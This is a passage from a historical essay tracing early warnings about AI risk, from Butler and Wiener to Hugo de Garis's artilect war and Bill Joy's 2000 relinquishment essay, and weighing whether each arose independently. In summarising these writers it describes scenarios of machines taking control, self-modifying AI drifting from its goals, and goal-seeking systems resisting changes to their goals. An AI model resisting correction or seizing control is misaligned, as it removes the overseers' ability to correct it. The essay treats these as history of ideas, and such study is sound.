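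Concern about AI risk is also less well documented than scientific discovery. Scientists get credit for being first, so they have a strong reason to publish. A programmer who became uneasy about AI in 1985 had no such reason and may have told nobody. The multiple-discovery model works better for studying who formulated the problem, since a worked-out argument has an author and a date, but it is of little use for studying who founded or funded an institute.

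### Six kinds of evidence

There are six kinds of evidence about whether a person arrived independently: dates, named sources, vocabulary and form of argument, recorded contact, testimony, and money.

Dates are most useful for ruling out influence, since nobody can borrow from a source that doesn't exist yet. A late date is much weaker evidence of influence, because people can hold an idea for years before they publish it. Simonton gives the example of the achromatic lens, which removes the colored fringes from a telescope's image. Chester Moore Hall devised one in 1728 and kept it secret. John Dollond, who was already working on the problem, heard about Hall's lens indirectly, reconstructed it, and patented it in 1758. Dollond learned from Hall's lens that the problem could be solved. Similarly, a researcher who hears that serious people fear AI and then works out the reasons alone is only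 partly independent.

A citation shows that the author knew the work by the time of publication, but not that the work caused the belief, because people often add references after they have made up their minds. A missing reference is even weaker evidence, because the author may have known the work without citing it. Antoine Lavoisier is sometimes listed as an independent discoverer of oxygen, but Carl Wilhelm Scheele had written to him about it and Joseph Priestley had told him in person. Simonton notes that Lavoisier disclosed neither communication.

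Vocabulary can reveal borrowing. The network coined "friendly AI" in its special sense, so anyone who uses it that way has met the network's ideas, perhaps indirectly. "Singularity" is less useful, since a writer could have taken it from Vinge or Kurzweil. The absence of such words is weak evidence of independence because borrowers can rename things. The political theorist Gaetano Mosca accused Vilfredo Pareto of taking his idea of a "political class" and calling it an "elite". In a passage quoted by Merton, Mosca complained that plagiarism is hard to prove in the social sciences because a concept can always be reworded. An argument's structure is harder to disguise, and the same premises in the same order with the same examples would be much better evidence of borrowing than a shared term.

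Recorded contact includes letters, emails, talks and minutes of meetings. Scheele's letter shows how one document can settle a case. Usually, though, a record shows only that somebody could have picked up an idea by a certain date. It may not show which way the idea went, or whether the listener accepted it (Dario Amodei did not in 2011). The lack of a record doesn't rule out contact either, since people could read the mailing lists without posting.

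Testimony is often the only evidence of what someone privately believed, but honest people can be wrong about where their ideas came from. Psychologists call a forgotten memory that comes back feeling like a new idea cryptomnesia, and Merton collected many examples. Sigmund Freud came to suspect that free association owed something to an essay in a book he had been given at fourteen, though he couldn't remember reading the essay. Otto Loewi woke one night with the idea for an experiment showing that nerves transmit their impulses chemically. Years later, a former student reminded him that he had reported the basic idea 18 years before that night. Since Loewi forgot an idea of his own, someone who worries about AI could easily forget the mailing-list post where they first read about the risk.

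Motives can also distort what people say about their influences. Merton's rule of thumb was that if a biography calls a scientist indifferent to priority, there is a good chance it will describe that scientist in a priority fight not many pages later. With AI risk, a professor with skeptical colleagues has a reason to play down a debt to Yudkowsky, while someone applying for the network's grants has a reason to play it up. Testimony is most useful if it is early or goes against the speaker's interest. It is also subject to a version of Galton's problem, since ten magazine profiles that repeat one interview amount to one piece of testimony.

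Funding records are the clearest records available and the best evidence of who organized and paid for the work, but they don't reliably show where a belief came from, because funders look for people who already agree with them. If someone issued a warning before receiving any money, the money can't have been the motive, but the idea may still have come from the network, as Jaan Tallinn's did.

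## Dates of publication: Hugo de Garis and the warnings printed before 2000

Several writers warned about intelligent machines before the Extropians list opened in 1991, so they could not have got the concern from that list or from the Singularity Institute. One of them, the Australian AI researcher Hugo de Garis, was still making much the same argument twenty years later.

### From Butler to Vinge

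The English writer Samuel Butler published "Darwin among the Machines" in a New Zealand newspaper in June 1863, less than four years after *On the Origin of Species*. He suggested that machines would eventually replace people as the dominant form of life, and called for "war to the death" against them. Butler was a satirist, so it is hard to tell how much of this he meant.

Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, took Butler's idea more literally. In a talk in Manchester in 1951, he supposed for the sake of argument that thinking machines were possible. He thought they would soon outstrip human abilities, so at some stage people should "expect the machines to take control", as in Butler's novel *Erewhon*, but he proposed nothing to prevent it.

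Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and animals), was more worried. In *Science* in May 1960 he pointed out that a machine may act too fast for people to step in once they have started it, so they need to be sure beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Such a machine could do harm without being hostile or even especially intelligent. Wiener's warning is the closest of those printed before 2000 to the network's later formulation. The *Timeline of AI safety* quotes Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell, who wrote in 2016 that Wiener had stated the problem clearly and "we still have not solved it".

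I. J. Good's 1965 paper is better known, mostly for its remark about a docile machine. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an extract from his 2013 book, Barrat notes that people usually leave out the paper's opening sentence: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good wanted the machine built soon, though he expected trouble from it. In a 1962 essay, he predicted that intelligent machines would cause overpopulation, by eliminating disease, and unemployment, by designing efficient robots, but he thought they could also suggest remedies.

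Good later changed his mind. In 1998, when he was 82, the IEEE Computer Society gave him an award and asked him for a short biography. Writing in the third person, he said he now suspected that "survival" in his opening sentence should be "extinction". He thought international competition would prevent people from stopping a machine takeover, and wrote, "He thinks we are lemmings." Nobody read the biography aloud at the ceremony, and Barrat got a copy from Good's longtime assistant, Leslie Pendleton, after Good died in 2009. Good wrote it two years before the Singularity Institute opened, so his pessimism can't have come from the institute, whose founders can hardly have learned it from him.

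In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium in 1993, Vernor Vinge predicted that within thirty years people would be able to create superhuman intelligence, and that "shortly after, the human era will be ended." He then asked whether anybody could guide events so that people survived.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, expected much the same future and welcomed it. In *Mind Children* (October 1988), he argued that machines could reach human intelligence within fifty years and that people should think of them as their descendants. In *The Age of Robots* (1993), he ranked the best robots of the day with the simpler invertebrates and thought that a decade of faster computers could bring them up to the level of reptiles. By 1998 he was predicting human-level machines by 2040 and said they would "share our goals and values". Bill Joy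 later used Moravec's forecasts to argue for giving up the technology.

Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, feared the future Moravec hoped for. His *March of the Machines* (1997) warned that machines more intelligent than people would come to dominate humanity. In 1998 he had a surgeon implant a chip in his arm, and he came to argue that people should keep up with machines by merging with them.

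Other warnings were less famous. In 1966 Cecil Maxwell predicted that countries would hand over decisions to "mechanical ministers", because countries that had already done so would dominate any that refused. In an interview for Pamela McCorduck's history of AI, *Machines Who Think* (1979), the computer scientist Edward Fredkin discussed how hard it would be to match a superintelligent machine's goals to human ones.

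### De Garis in 1989

De Garis was born in Sydney in 1947 and studied mathematics and theoretical physics. He worked in the computer industry for some years, grew bored, and at 40 returned to university in Brussels for a doctorate in AI. He was still a student when *AI Magazine* published his article *What If AI Succeeds?* on 15 June 1989 (de Garis, 1989). He wrote that one question would probably dominate 21st-century politics: "Who or what is to be the dominant species on this planet?" He asked for a world conference to debate it.

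De Garis had written a companion piece for philosophers the month before, *The 21st. Century Artilect* (1990). It used "artilect", short for artificial intellect, to mean a machine intelligent enough to redesign itself. He accepted that people would also build intelligent machines that stayed obedient, but those didn't worry him.

An artilect would try out changes on itself and keep the ones that worked, a process de Garis called Darwinian. The smarter it became, the better and faster it would redesign itself, until it surpassed people as far as people surpass mice. But the changes would be partly random, and nobody would be intelligent enough to predict their effects. One might alter the machine's "moral circuits" so that it stopped feeling sympathy for human beings. If materials were then scarce, it might decide to get rid of the species that used the most. De Garis wrote that an atomic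 bomb, by comparison, at least has the advantage of being "totally stupid".

De Garis argued that a machine needs a standard to judge whether a change is an improvement. If the machine can also change its most basic standards, it has nothing left to judge those changes by. He thought it might then have to fall back on survival, as in biological evolution. An initial moral code, such as Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, would be no protection because the machine could change that too.

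By 1989, de Garis feared that AI could lead to human extinction. He also thought that stopping its development would be hard, because nobody could enforce a ban without a world government and armies would say that they couldn't risk falling behind in intelligent "soldier robots". He claimed that a growing number of AI researchers shared his concern, but he cited only two works as evidence, including one of his own.

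### Building artificial brains

De Garis is unusual among people who have warned about AI because he spent most of his career trying to build what he feared. *The Artilect War* (de Garis 2001), a draft of the book he published in 2005, describes the work in detail.

De Garis started with genetic algorithms, programs that imitate natural selection. He generated 100 random strings of 2,048 bits, and each string set the strengths of the 256 connections in a network of 16 artificial neurons. Each network controlled a pair of simulated stick legs. He kept the strings whose legs walked farthest, copied them with small random changes, and repeated the process hundreds of times until the legs walked well.

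In 1992 an engineer told de Garis about a kind of chip that can be rewired any number of times by loading a string of bits. De Garis realized he could evolve circuits directly in hardware, which would be far faster than simulating them. He called this evolvable hardware, and it became a research field with its own conferences. The next year he moved to a laboratory in Kyoto and announced he would build an artificial brain with a billion neurons by 2001. Other researchers, who mostly worked with tens or hundreds of neurons, laughed at him.

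By 2001 de Garis's machine could handle about 75 million neurons and evolve a circuit of about a thousand neurons in a few seconds. He admitted that he still had no artificial brain, because his team hadn't yet evolved and connected the thousands of circuits it needed.

De Garis's work on evolving circuits helps explain one part of his fear. Someone who evolves a circuit only has to measure how well it performs, and doesn't need to understand how it works. De Garis considered this the method's great strength, because it would let engineers make things too complex for them to design. It also means they can't predict how those things will behave. But his own success can't have caused the fear, since he expressed it in print three years before he thought of evolvable hardware and at about the time he began evolving networks.

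### The argument for an artilect war

De Garis wrote only a few sentences about the prospect of war between people in the 1990 article, but it later became his main subject. In 2008 he set out the argument step by step in *The Artilect War*, a conference paper with the same title as his book.

He began with what machines could become. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with 10⁴ connections each, and he supposed that each connection carries at most 10 bits a second. That gives

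10¹¹ × 10⁴ × 10 = 10¹⁶ bits per second.

De Garis expected that engineers could store a bit on a single atom by 2020. An object that fits in the hand has about 10²⁴ atoms, and if each could switch 10¹⁵ times a second, the object would process 10³⁹ bits per second. He rounded this up to 10⁴⁰, which is 10²⁴ times the figure for the brain. A machine the size of an asteroid would reach 10⁵² bits per second, or 10³⁶ times the brain's figure.

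The 2020 date was badly wrong for any memory on sale. The comparison also covers only raw speed, and de Garis conceded that the fastest supercomputers of 2008 were close to the brain's rate without being intelligent. He relied on neuroscience to supply what was missing. His argument doesn't depend on such enormous numbers, since a machine only somewhat better than people at everything would be enough to start the dispute he predicted.

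In de Garis's scenario, people buy household robots that get cleverer every year, and humanity eventually splits over whether there should be a limit. The Cosmists, as he called them, want to build artilects and see creating the next stage of evolution as almost a religious duty. The Terrans want to stop them, because they think the only way to be certain that artilects never exterminate humanity is never to build any. A third group, the Cyborgs, hopes to avoid the choice by adding artificial parts to their own brains. De Garis thought this would make things worse, since Terrans would regard an advanced cyborg as an artilect in disguise and would not be able to tell who was one.

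The two sides can't easily compromise. Companies will be making too much money from intelligent machines to stop, and China and the United States will each fear that the other is building better robot soldiers. Terrans will know that they can win only while artilects are still weak, so they have a reason to strike first and kill the Cosmists, perhaps millions of them, to save billions of other people. The Cosmists can follow the same reasoning, so they arm themselves in advance.

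As the last step, de Garis estimated the number of dead. He plotted the deaths in major wars, from about 1 million in the Napoleonic Wars to 20 million in the First World War and 50 to 100 million in the Second, and extended the curve to the late 21st century. This gave him billions of deaths, which he called "gigadeath".

That extrapolation is the weakest part of the argument. It rests on three wars, and the curve had failed to hold for sixty years when he presented it. The reasoning about a first strike is better, because it only requires Terrans to believe that a deadline is coming and that they would lose after it, without anyone being irrational or cruel.

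De Garis cited votes he held after his lectures as evidence that people would divide bitterly. He asked audiences whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk of extinction. He had expected about 10% to say yes, but the usual result was close to an even split. However, people who attend a lecture on godlike machines are not a random sample, and voting yes in a lecture hall has no consequences. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel wrote a friendly profile, *Hugo de Garis*, in about 2001 and found de Garis's forecast much less convincing than his engineering. Goertzel thought that if there was another world war, it would be about "religion and money and national pride".

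De Garis used "climbing time" for the years between the first signs of real intelligence in machines and the point where their intelligence rises sharply. He wrote in the 2001 draft that if this took less than about five years, the war would not happen, because people wouldn't have time to form sides and fight. Humanity might instead face the artilects themselves, in what he called a species dominance war, with no chance of winning. He expected the climb to take at least ten years and probably much longer. Good and Yudkowsky both thought a much faster climb was possible, so they worried about a scenario that de Garis mostly set aside.

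### Drifting goals and badly chosen ones

Wiener's machine and Bostrom's paperclip maximizer do harm because they pursue exactly the goal people gave them. In principle, people could prevent this by choosing a better goal at the start. De Garis thought a good initial goal wouldn't solve the problem, because a machine that keeps modifying itself may not keep that goal.

The two fears lead to nearly opposite predictions about what an advanced machine would do with its goals. Burden et al. describe a 2008 argument by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro that a goal-seeking system will resist changes to its goal, because it is less likely to achieve a goal it no longer has. This is a serious objection to de Garis's version, in which the machine experiments on its basic standards more or less at random. He could reply that a machine may change its goals by accident while trying to improve something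 else, and that a system produced by evolution may have no clearly stated goal to protect.

The danger de Garis described also calls for different work than the danger of a badly specified goal. Researchers can study how to specify goals, and much of the later field does that. De Garis saw no technical solution. He wanted politicians and philosophers to decide whether anyone should build artilects, and he hoped they would start early. He predicted that people would go to war over the risk before anyone knew whether artilects would be kind, so the war would happen even if every artilect turned out to be.

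De Garis was never neutral about the outcome, but for about ten years he presented both sides without choosing, until friends accused him of hypocrisy. He then wrote that "publicly I'm Terran", since he was trying to raise the alarm, but "Privately I'm Cosmist". He thought it would be a cosmic tragedy if humanity never built artilects, and he was horrified that people might remember him as the "father of gigadeath". His case shows that someone can sincerely fear an outcome and work toward it for decades. Yudkowsky was in a similar position between 2000 and 2002, before he stopped working toward the outcome he feared.

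### De Garis and the network

*What If AI Succeeds?* came out when Yudkowsky was nine, two years before the Extropians list began and eleven years before the Singularity Institute opened. Under the narrow and middle boundaries, the date alone rules out the network as the source of de Garis's concern.

The wide boundary is slightly less clear, because the Foresight Institute dates from 1986 and one account puts the start of the Extropy Institute in 1988. Both were in California, while de Garis was studying in Brussels. His 1990 article cites AI researchers and popular books about computers and the mind, but nothing from transhumanist circles. I think it's very unlikely that he got the idea from those circles.

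The first recorded influence was from de Garis to the Extropians. In August 1997, Finney (1997) summarized de Garis's *Wired* interview for the Extropians list in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*. He noted that Moravec expected a quiet period after the machines left for space, while de Garis expected Terrans to chase the Cosmists there and try to destroy them. Two years later, someone posted de Garis's prediction again in *Artilects & stuff*, introducing it as "Probably old hat to most".

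List members read de Garis but had a low opinion of him. In September 1999 Yudkowsky complained that de Garis imagined the two sides settling their dispute in a planetary debating match instead of by war, and placed him in "the same fantasyland as most alleged futurists". The passage that had started the discussion predicted a war killing billions, so Yudkowsky can't have read it very carefully. The following January, Yudkowsky predicted that de Garis's method would produce "a big honkin' earthworm" and doubted that it could produce a brain at all.

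In June 2000 the Discovery Channel was due to show a documentary about the artilect war, and a list member joked that it was all Bill Joy's fault. Yudkowsky (2000) replied that de Garis had been "doing this long before Bill Joy", then dismissed both men as people who enjoyed looking concerned on television. His acknowledgement that de Garis came first is useful testimony because he had no wish to flatter him.

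Others in the discussion were kinder. The transhumanist Anders Sandberg thought de Garis was exaggerating, but credited him with trying to think ahead. Brian Atkins wrote that nobody could say for sure whether the first AI would "kill everyone", and suggested discussing how much of the risk people could manage. Atkins and Yudkowsky were arguing about de Garis a month before they helped found the Singularity Institute, though it would be too much to say that he inspired it.

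His closer ties came later, mainly through Goertzel, who had also taken part in the Extropians list. In about 2001 Goertzel said he knew de Garis "a little". In March 2008 Goertzel co-edited the proceedings of the first AGI conference, in Memphis, where de Garis (2008) published his paper on the war. The two also co-edited a journal issue on artificial brains, according to Singularity Weblog's *Hugo de Garis on AI*. De Garis ran a laboratory at Xiamen University in China until he retired in 2010. *Dr. Ben Goertzel on Artificial General Intelligence, Transhumanism and Open Source* (2011) lists Goertzel as a research professor at the same university and an adviser to the Singularity Institute.

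De Garis also argued with Ray Kurzweil on the BBC, and Kurzweil's website published de Garis's essay *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*. By then de Garis was moving in the same circles as the network but had little respect for its best-known institute, which he called the "Singhilarity Institute", according to the blog post *Will a small tech elite pit themselves against the rest of humanity* (2015).

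If these contacts had shaped de Garis's views, his later texts should show it. Some of his vocabulary did change, with "singularity" absent from the 1990 article but included in the glossary of the 2001 draft. His main argument was still about self-improving machines, their indifference to people, and a conflict between Cosmists and Terrans. He didn't adopt the idea of friendly AI, and the 2008 paper's only reference is to his own book.

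By 2001 de Garis had spent about a year trying to persuade Peter Singer to write a book on the ethics of artilects. Singer replied that he couldn't decide whether de Garis's ideas were those of a "total flake" or a "genius ahead of his time".

### Ancestors and parallel routes

Several of these early writers had read one another, and the network's founders had read some of them, so the dates do not show that each writer, or the network, reached the worry independently.

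| | Date | Feared or welcomed the outcome | Connection with the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butler | 1863 | Feared, perhaps in jest | Indirect, through Turing |
| Turing | 1951 | Expected it calmly | Possibly through Good, a colleague |
| Wiener | 1960 | Feared | No clear line |
| Good | 1965 | Welcomed, then feared by 1998 | Vinge quoted him, and Yudkowsky credits him |
| Moravec | 1988 | Welcomed | Extropians discussed his work |
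| De Garis | 1989 | Both | Extropians read and mocked him |
| Vinge | 1993 | Feared | Yudkowsky traces his vocation to him |
| Warwick | 1997 | Feared | Unclear |

The table contains a possible chain of influence from Butler to Yudkowsky. Turing mentioned Butler's novel in 1951. Good worked with Turing on codebreaking during the Second World War, and they talked about intelligent machines over games of chess. Vinge quoted Good's central paragraph in *Technological Singularity* (there is a copy on Moravec's website), and Yudkowsky read Vinge.

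The link between Turing and Good is the weakest. Barrat found that they discussed thinking machines, but not that they discussed losing control of them. Good gave a different origin for his paper in a 1996 interview, saying he wrote it after looking into neural networks, which IBM had asked him to evaluate in 1960. The links from Good to Vinge and from Vinge to Yudkowsky are solid. Good and Vinge are therefore ancestors of the network, and counting them as separate discoverers alongside it would repeat the mistake that Galton pointed out to Tylor.

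Although de Garis took nothing from the network, both may have drawn on Good's ideas. His 1990 article doesn't cite Good, but its subtitle uses Good's term "Ultra Intelligent Machine", and it contains a version of the intelligence explosion. In it, de Garis also calls people naive for expecting artilects to obey "with docility", where Good had hoped for a machine that was "docile enough". Three such matches are probably not a coincidence. De Garis may have encountered Good's ideas secondhand in the popular books he did cite. He also cited a chapter of *Machines Who Think*, the book with Fredkin's comments on controlling superintelligent machines.

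If so, de Garis's and Yudkowsky's ideas of an intelligence explosion both trace back to Good. De Garis got the self-improving machine from an older discussion and added the drifting morals, the two camps and the war. Yudkowsky got it from Vinge and at first added the hope of reaching it sooner. De Garis's fear still counts as an independent arrival, even though the idea it built on was shared.

Wiener may be a better example of multiple discovery. His point about purposes is very close to Yudkowsky's later worry about goals, and the *Timeline of AI safety* records that Jonah Sinick noted the similarity in 2013. Yudkowsky had written in 2006 that there were no major works on the subject to cite, which would be odd if he had taken the problem from Wiener. Either he didn't think Wiener's 1960 article in *Science* went far enough to count, or he didn't know it and rediscovered an idea published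 19 years before he was born.

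## Sources named in the text: Bill Joy's essay of 2000

Bill Joy's *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) describes the conversation that first alarmed him and the books he turned to afterwards. With Wiener and de Garis, historians have to guess what the author had read from dates and echoes in the text. Joy was chief scientist of Sun Microsystems and had written much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system, so readers couldn't easily dismiss him as an enemy of computers.

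### From a hotel bar to Los Alamos

In autumn 1998 Joy spoke at Telecosm, a technology conference. He was sitting in the hotel bar with John Searle, a philosopher who studies consciousness, when Ray Kurzweil joined them. Kurzweil argued that people would become robots or merge with them, and Searle objected that robots couldn't be conscious. Joy had always thought of such talk as science fiction, but he respected Kurzweil's record as an inventor. Kurzweil gave him part of the then-unpublished *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and Joy felt sure that it understated the dangers.

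The passage that troubled Joy most was a quotation in Kurzweil's book. It describes two possible outcomes if machines can do everything better than people. In one, people let machines make more and more decisions because the machines decide better, until the system is too complex for people to run. This happens without people deliberately handing over power or machines seizing it, but turning the machines off "would amount to suicide". In the other, a small elite keeps control of the machines and no longer needs anyone else's labor. Readers learned only on the next page that the passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and badly injured a friend of Joy's. Joy called Kaczynski's actions criminally insane but saw "some merit in the reasoning".

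At about the same time, Joy found Hans Moravec's book *Robot*. Moravec compared people to the marsupials of South America, which almost all died out within a few thousand years of meeting placental mammals from the north. He wrote that in a completely free market, competing robot industries would drive up the price of matter, energy and space until people couldn't afford to live, though taxes on the robots might support them for a long while. Joy flew to Los Angeles to ask the computer designer Danny Hillis about this. Hillis told him that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them.

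In the mid-1980s Joy read *Engines of Creation*, in which Eric Drexler imagined tiny machines that could build almost anything atom by atom, and it left him feeling calm about the future. In October 1989 he spoke at the first nanotechnology conference of the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had started, and warned that scientists couldn't ignore the ethical issues. Physicists then persuaded him that nanotechnology wouldn't work any time soon, and he moved on to internet software.

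In the summer of 1999 the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told Joy that circuits made from single molecules were now practical. This made Drexler's machines seem possible again. It also meant that computers, which Joy had expected to reach physical limits in about 2010, could go on improving for another 30 years. He calculated that by 2030 they could be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which he thought was enough for what Kurzweil and Moravec described.

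Joy used the example of the atomic scientists to argue that engineers should say no earlier than those scientists had. He retold how J. Robert Oppenheimer's team kept working on the bomb after Germany surrendered, although Hitler had been the reason for building it. Some of them had worried that the first test might set fire to the atmosphere, but they went ahead after a revised calculation put the chance at three in a million. The physicist Freeman Dyson later said that the bomb was dropped because nobody "had the courage or the foresight to say no".

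### The argument for relinquishment

Joy's argument starts from the idea that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics might produce things that copy themselves, such as an engineered virus, whereas a bomb goes off only once. The worst case in nanotechnology is "gray goo", in which tiny machines multiply until they have destroyed all life.

Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large facilities, so for decades only governments could build them. Joy thought the new technologies would need only knowledge, which would let small groups or individuals cause mass destruction. In an interview for Garreau's (2000) *Washington Post* story, *From Internet Scientist, a Preview of Extinction*, he said the problem would be "rogue individuals" instead of rogue states.

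Joy considered two ways out and rejected both. Drexler had proposed a shield of protective nanomachines, a kind of immune system for the planet, but Joy thought it might attack the life it was supposed to protect. Moving into space would leave most people behind, and the danger might follow those who left. The remaining option was relinquishment, which meant limiting development of the most dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

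Joy had a precedent, since the United States had given up biological weapons without waiting for other countries, and treaties later banned biological and chemical weapons more widely. He admitted that companies would be harder to check on than weapons laboratories. He suggested inspections, a code of conduct like doctors' Hippocratic oath, and whistleblowing. When Garreau asked how he personally would stop the technologies, Joy talked briefly about Sun's ethics and then said, "I'm trailing off here."

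### How much of the essay concerns AI

Intelligent machines prompted Joy's worry and dominate the opening of his essay, but they don't fit its main argument very well. Engineered plagues and gray goo are dangerous because they copy themselves and because one person could release them. In Kaczynski's first scenario, the machines only have to make good decisions, and nothing needs to replicate and nobody needs to be malicious. Moravec's scenario requires an economy of robot firms, which no one person could set up. Joy connected the two kinds of danger by supposing that an intelligent robot would soon make evolved copies of itself, so that it was "only a small step to a robot species".

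Joy didn't discuss what goals such a machine would have or how its designers might choose them, and he didn't mention Good's intelligence explosion. His most original point about AI came from his own career. After struggling for decades to make software reliable, he concluded that "we tend to overestimate our design abilities". This is a good reason to doubt that people will keep control of much more complicated programs, but he gave it only a few sentences.

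On the Extropians list, a member signing as Hal took the essay's title to mean that machines would carry on the human legacy without people, and complained that Joy "never actually makes this point". That is a little harsh, since Joy did write that he might be creating tools for "the technology that may replace our species", though he relied on Kurzweil and Moravec to show that this could happen. He was certainly concerned about AI risk, but he didn't turn that concern into a problem other researchers could work on.

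### What the Extropians made of it

Joy's essay was on newsstands in *Wired* by 13 March 2000, before the Singularity Institute existed and while Yudkowsky still wanted to build superintelligence quickly. That July, he and his co-founders started the institute to speed up the development of superintelligence, one of the things Joy had asked the world to give up.

The Extropians treated Joy as a stranger. Max More, a philosopher who had helped found the Extropy Institute, replied to him that May in the institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He complained that the institute "never heard from Joy" before the essay came out, and that a little research would have shown Joy that Extropians had already addressed the danger of "explosively evolving, unfriendly AI". More read the essay carelessly, placing Moravec in the hotel bar instead of Searle. But he knew who had been in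 touch with his institute, and he would have gained by claiming Joy as a pupil. Fehlinger (2000), in *Bill Joy*, a message to the list, similarly wondered whether Joy had "only just now woken up to these possibilities", which is roughly what Joy reported.

Few of them called the dangers imaginary. A member called den Otter agreed that advanced technologies "will probably kill us all sooner or later", but thought stopping progress was neither possible nor desirable. Another member questioned why people should resist being replaced by their "mind children", and suspected that the urge to resist was "mindless genetic programming talking". In June 2000 Yudkowsky dismissed relinquishment as utterly unrealistic. The following February, by then a research fellow at his new institute, he wrote that the threats Joy described were "more or less real" but the remedies were unworkable.

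*Wired*'s readers were more sympathetic. The magazine printed 85 responses in July, and *Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000), a post to the list, reports with disappointment that most were favorable.

Joy did meet people from these circles after the essay came out. An announcement that Engelbart forwarded in *Hofstadter's Saturday, April 1st, Special* (2000) lists him with Kurzweil and Moravec at a Stanford symposium on whether robots would replace humanity by 2100. In May he went to a Foresight Institute gathering in Palo Alto, and photographs on the institute's *Spring 2000 Foresight/IMM Senior Associates Gathering* (2000) show him there. The program, the institute's *Spring 2000 Senior Associates Gathering* (2000), included a session on runaway AI, for which the AI developer Peter Voss wrote that it was hard to see how people could "contain, control, or outsmart it". Nick Bostrom was scheduled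 to help with a session on robotics.

This was also where the Singularity Institute's three founders discussed starting it. Yudkowsky had rushed out a new version of his plan for building a superhuman AI in time for the event, according to Timelines Wiki. Atkins was disappointed that very few people there wanted to accelerate the singularity. There is no record that any of the three talked to Joy, and a conversation in May couldn't have influenced his essay, which was printed in March.

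There is better evidence that Joy influenced Foresight. Its members had spent a year drafting safety guidelines for nanotechnology and were still debating whether to publish them widely when his essay appeared. They then revised the guidelines and planned to put them on the web for comment.

### A shared forecast and a separate fear

Joy is independent under the narrow boundary because of the essay's date, and under the middle boundary because he doesn't appear to have corresponded with the Singularity Institute's future founders.

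Joy's 1989 talk at the Foresight conference puts him inside the network's wide boundary. But he was there for nanotechnology, and by his own account he didn't start worrying about robots until nine years later. His later reading overlaps more with the network's. Extropians had been discussing Moravec for years, and the member who wrote about "mind children" counted Moravec as a fellow Extropian. Kurzweil's 1999 book reached both Joy and Bostrom. Joy and the network therefore got the forecast that machines would soon surpass people from common sources.

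Kurzweil and Moravec both looked forward to the future they described, but Joy became alarmed when he considered their forecasts alongside Kaczynski's passage, the history of the atomic bomb and his own trouble with software. Kaczynski published his manifesto in 1995, after more than twenty years in a Montana cabin without electricity, so he is very unlikely to have got his ideas from an internet mailing list.

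All this depends on Joy's own account, which is more reliable than most testimony. He published it within about 18 months of the conversation in the bar, and an executive had nothing to gain by crediting a murderer. The account may still be incomplete, because when he reread *Engines of Creation* in 1999, he was dismayed at how little he remembered of its long section on dangers. Drexler's book also discussed artificial intelligence, so it may have prepared Joy for Kurzweil's argument without his realizing it.

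### Brown and Duguid's reply

The main reply at the time came from John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a social researcher at Berkeley. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000), they accused Joy of tunnel vision for seeing technology's rapid advance but not how society would restrain it. They cited nuclear power, which futurists in the 1950s had predicted would come from a small plant in every home. Protesters, regulators, treaties and people living near Three Mile Island then slowed its development drastically. Genetically modified crops had met similar resistance in the year before the reply, as consumers boycotted them and Monsanto suspended research on sterile seeds.

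Brown and Duguid also thought that futurists count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", assuming that once somebody takes the first step, all the others will be easy. Thomas Malthus had predicted mass starvation, and H. G. Wells had expected technology to crush society. Brown and Duguid believed that both men's warnings helped to prevent what they predicted.

Their nuclear example doesn't answer Joy's main point, that the new technologies would be unlike nuclear ones. Inspectors can find a reactor, but they would have trouble finding a dangerous design on somebody's computer. And the pressures that kept reactors out of people's homes didn't stop India and Pakistan from acquiring nuclear weapons, as Joy had noted.

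The point about Malthus and Wells helps Joy at least as much as it hurts him. If warnings work by getting society to act, somebody has to give them, and Joy was asking for the kind of collective action that Brown and Duguid expected. They ended by saying people should be grateful to him. In a longer version, *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), they agreed that self-replication was a profound challenge and said they wanted to put it in context.

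Their argument about nanotechnology was stronger. Drexler had worked with them at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto, and they knew that nobody had worked out in detail how to get from his simulations to a working device. They were wrong about robots. They wrote that machines would lack common sense for a long time because of their "inability to learn in any significant way". That was a fair description of the robots of 2000, but Joy was writing about 2030, and machine learning produced the powerful AI systems of the 2020s.

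Kurzweil concentrated on the remedy, arguing in *Wired*'s letters pages that banning broad areas of technology would drive them underground, where the least responsible people would have all the expertise. He preferred "fine-grained relinquishment", giving up particular dangerous lines of work and continuing with the rest. In *Promise and Peril* (2000), he added that the technologies were inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and oversight. Apart from inspections and conscience, Joy had no good answer to the problem of enforcement.

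### A quarter of a century later

Pethokoukis, in *'Why the Future Doesn't Need Us,' a quarter century later*, judged that Joy's essay hadn't been prescient. Self-replicating nanomachines were still science fiction, gene editing looked more promising than scary, and AI had only recently become powerful enough for a serious debate. He also suggested that fears like Joy's may have discouraged the American government's nanotechnology program from pursuing Drexler's machines. If so, the machines don't exist partly because of the warning, and their absence is weaker evidence that Joy was wrong. AI has come much closer to Joy's forecast than nanotechnology has.

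In January 2026 More and Yudkowsky debated the future of AI online with two other veterans of the Extropians list. More's position had hardly changed. In 2000 he had called aging and death the "serial extinction" of humanity and a reason to press on. According to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), he now argued that everyone alive is dying of aging and that AGI could help. Yudkowsky's position had changed greatly, and he now wanted a global treaty against superintelligence, with the United States and China prepared to bomb data centers in countries that broke it.

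MIRI likewise calls for people to "stop AI development altogether" until they know how to align it. This is Joy's remedy of relinquishment, but applied to only one technology, not necessarily permanently, and with far harsher enforcement than he ever suggested. MIRI's stated reason is that alignment work is not on track to succeed in time, so it seems to have reached Joy's remedy independently.

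## Citations and conference records: the machine ethics movement

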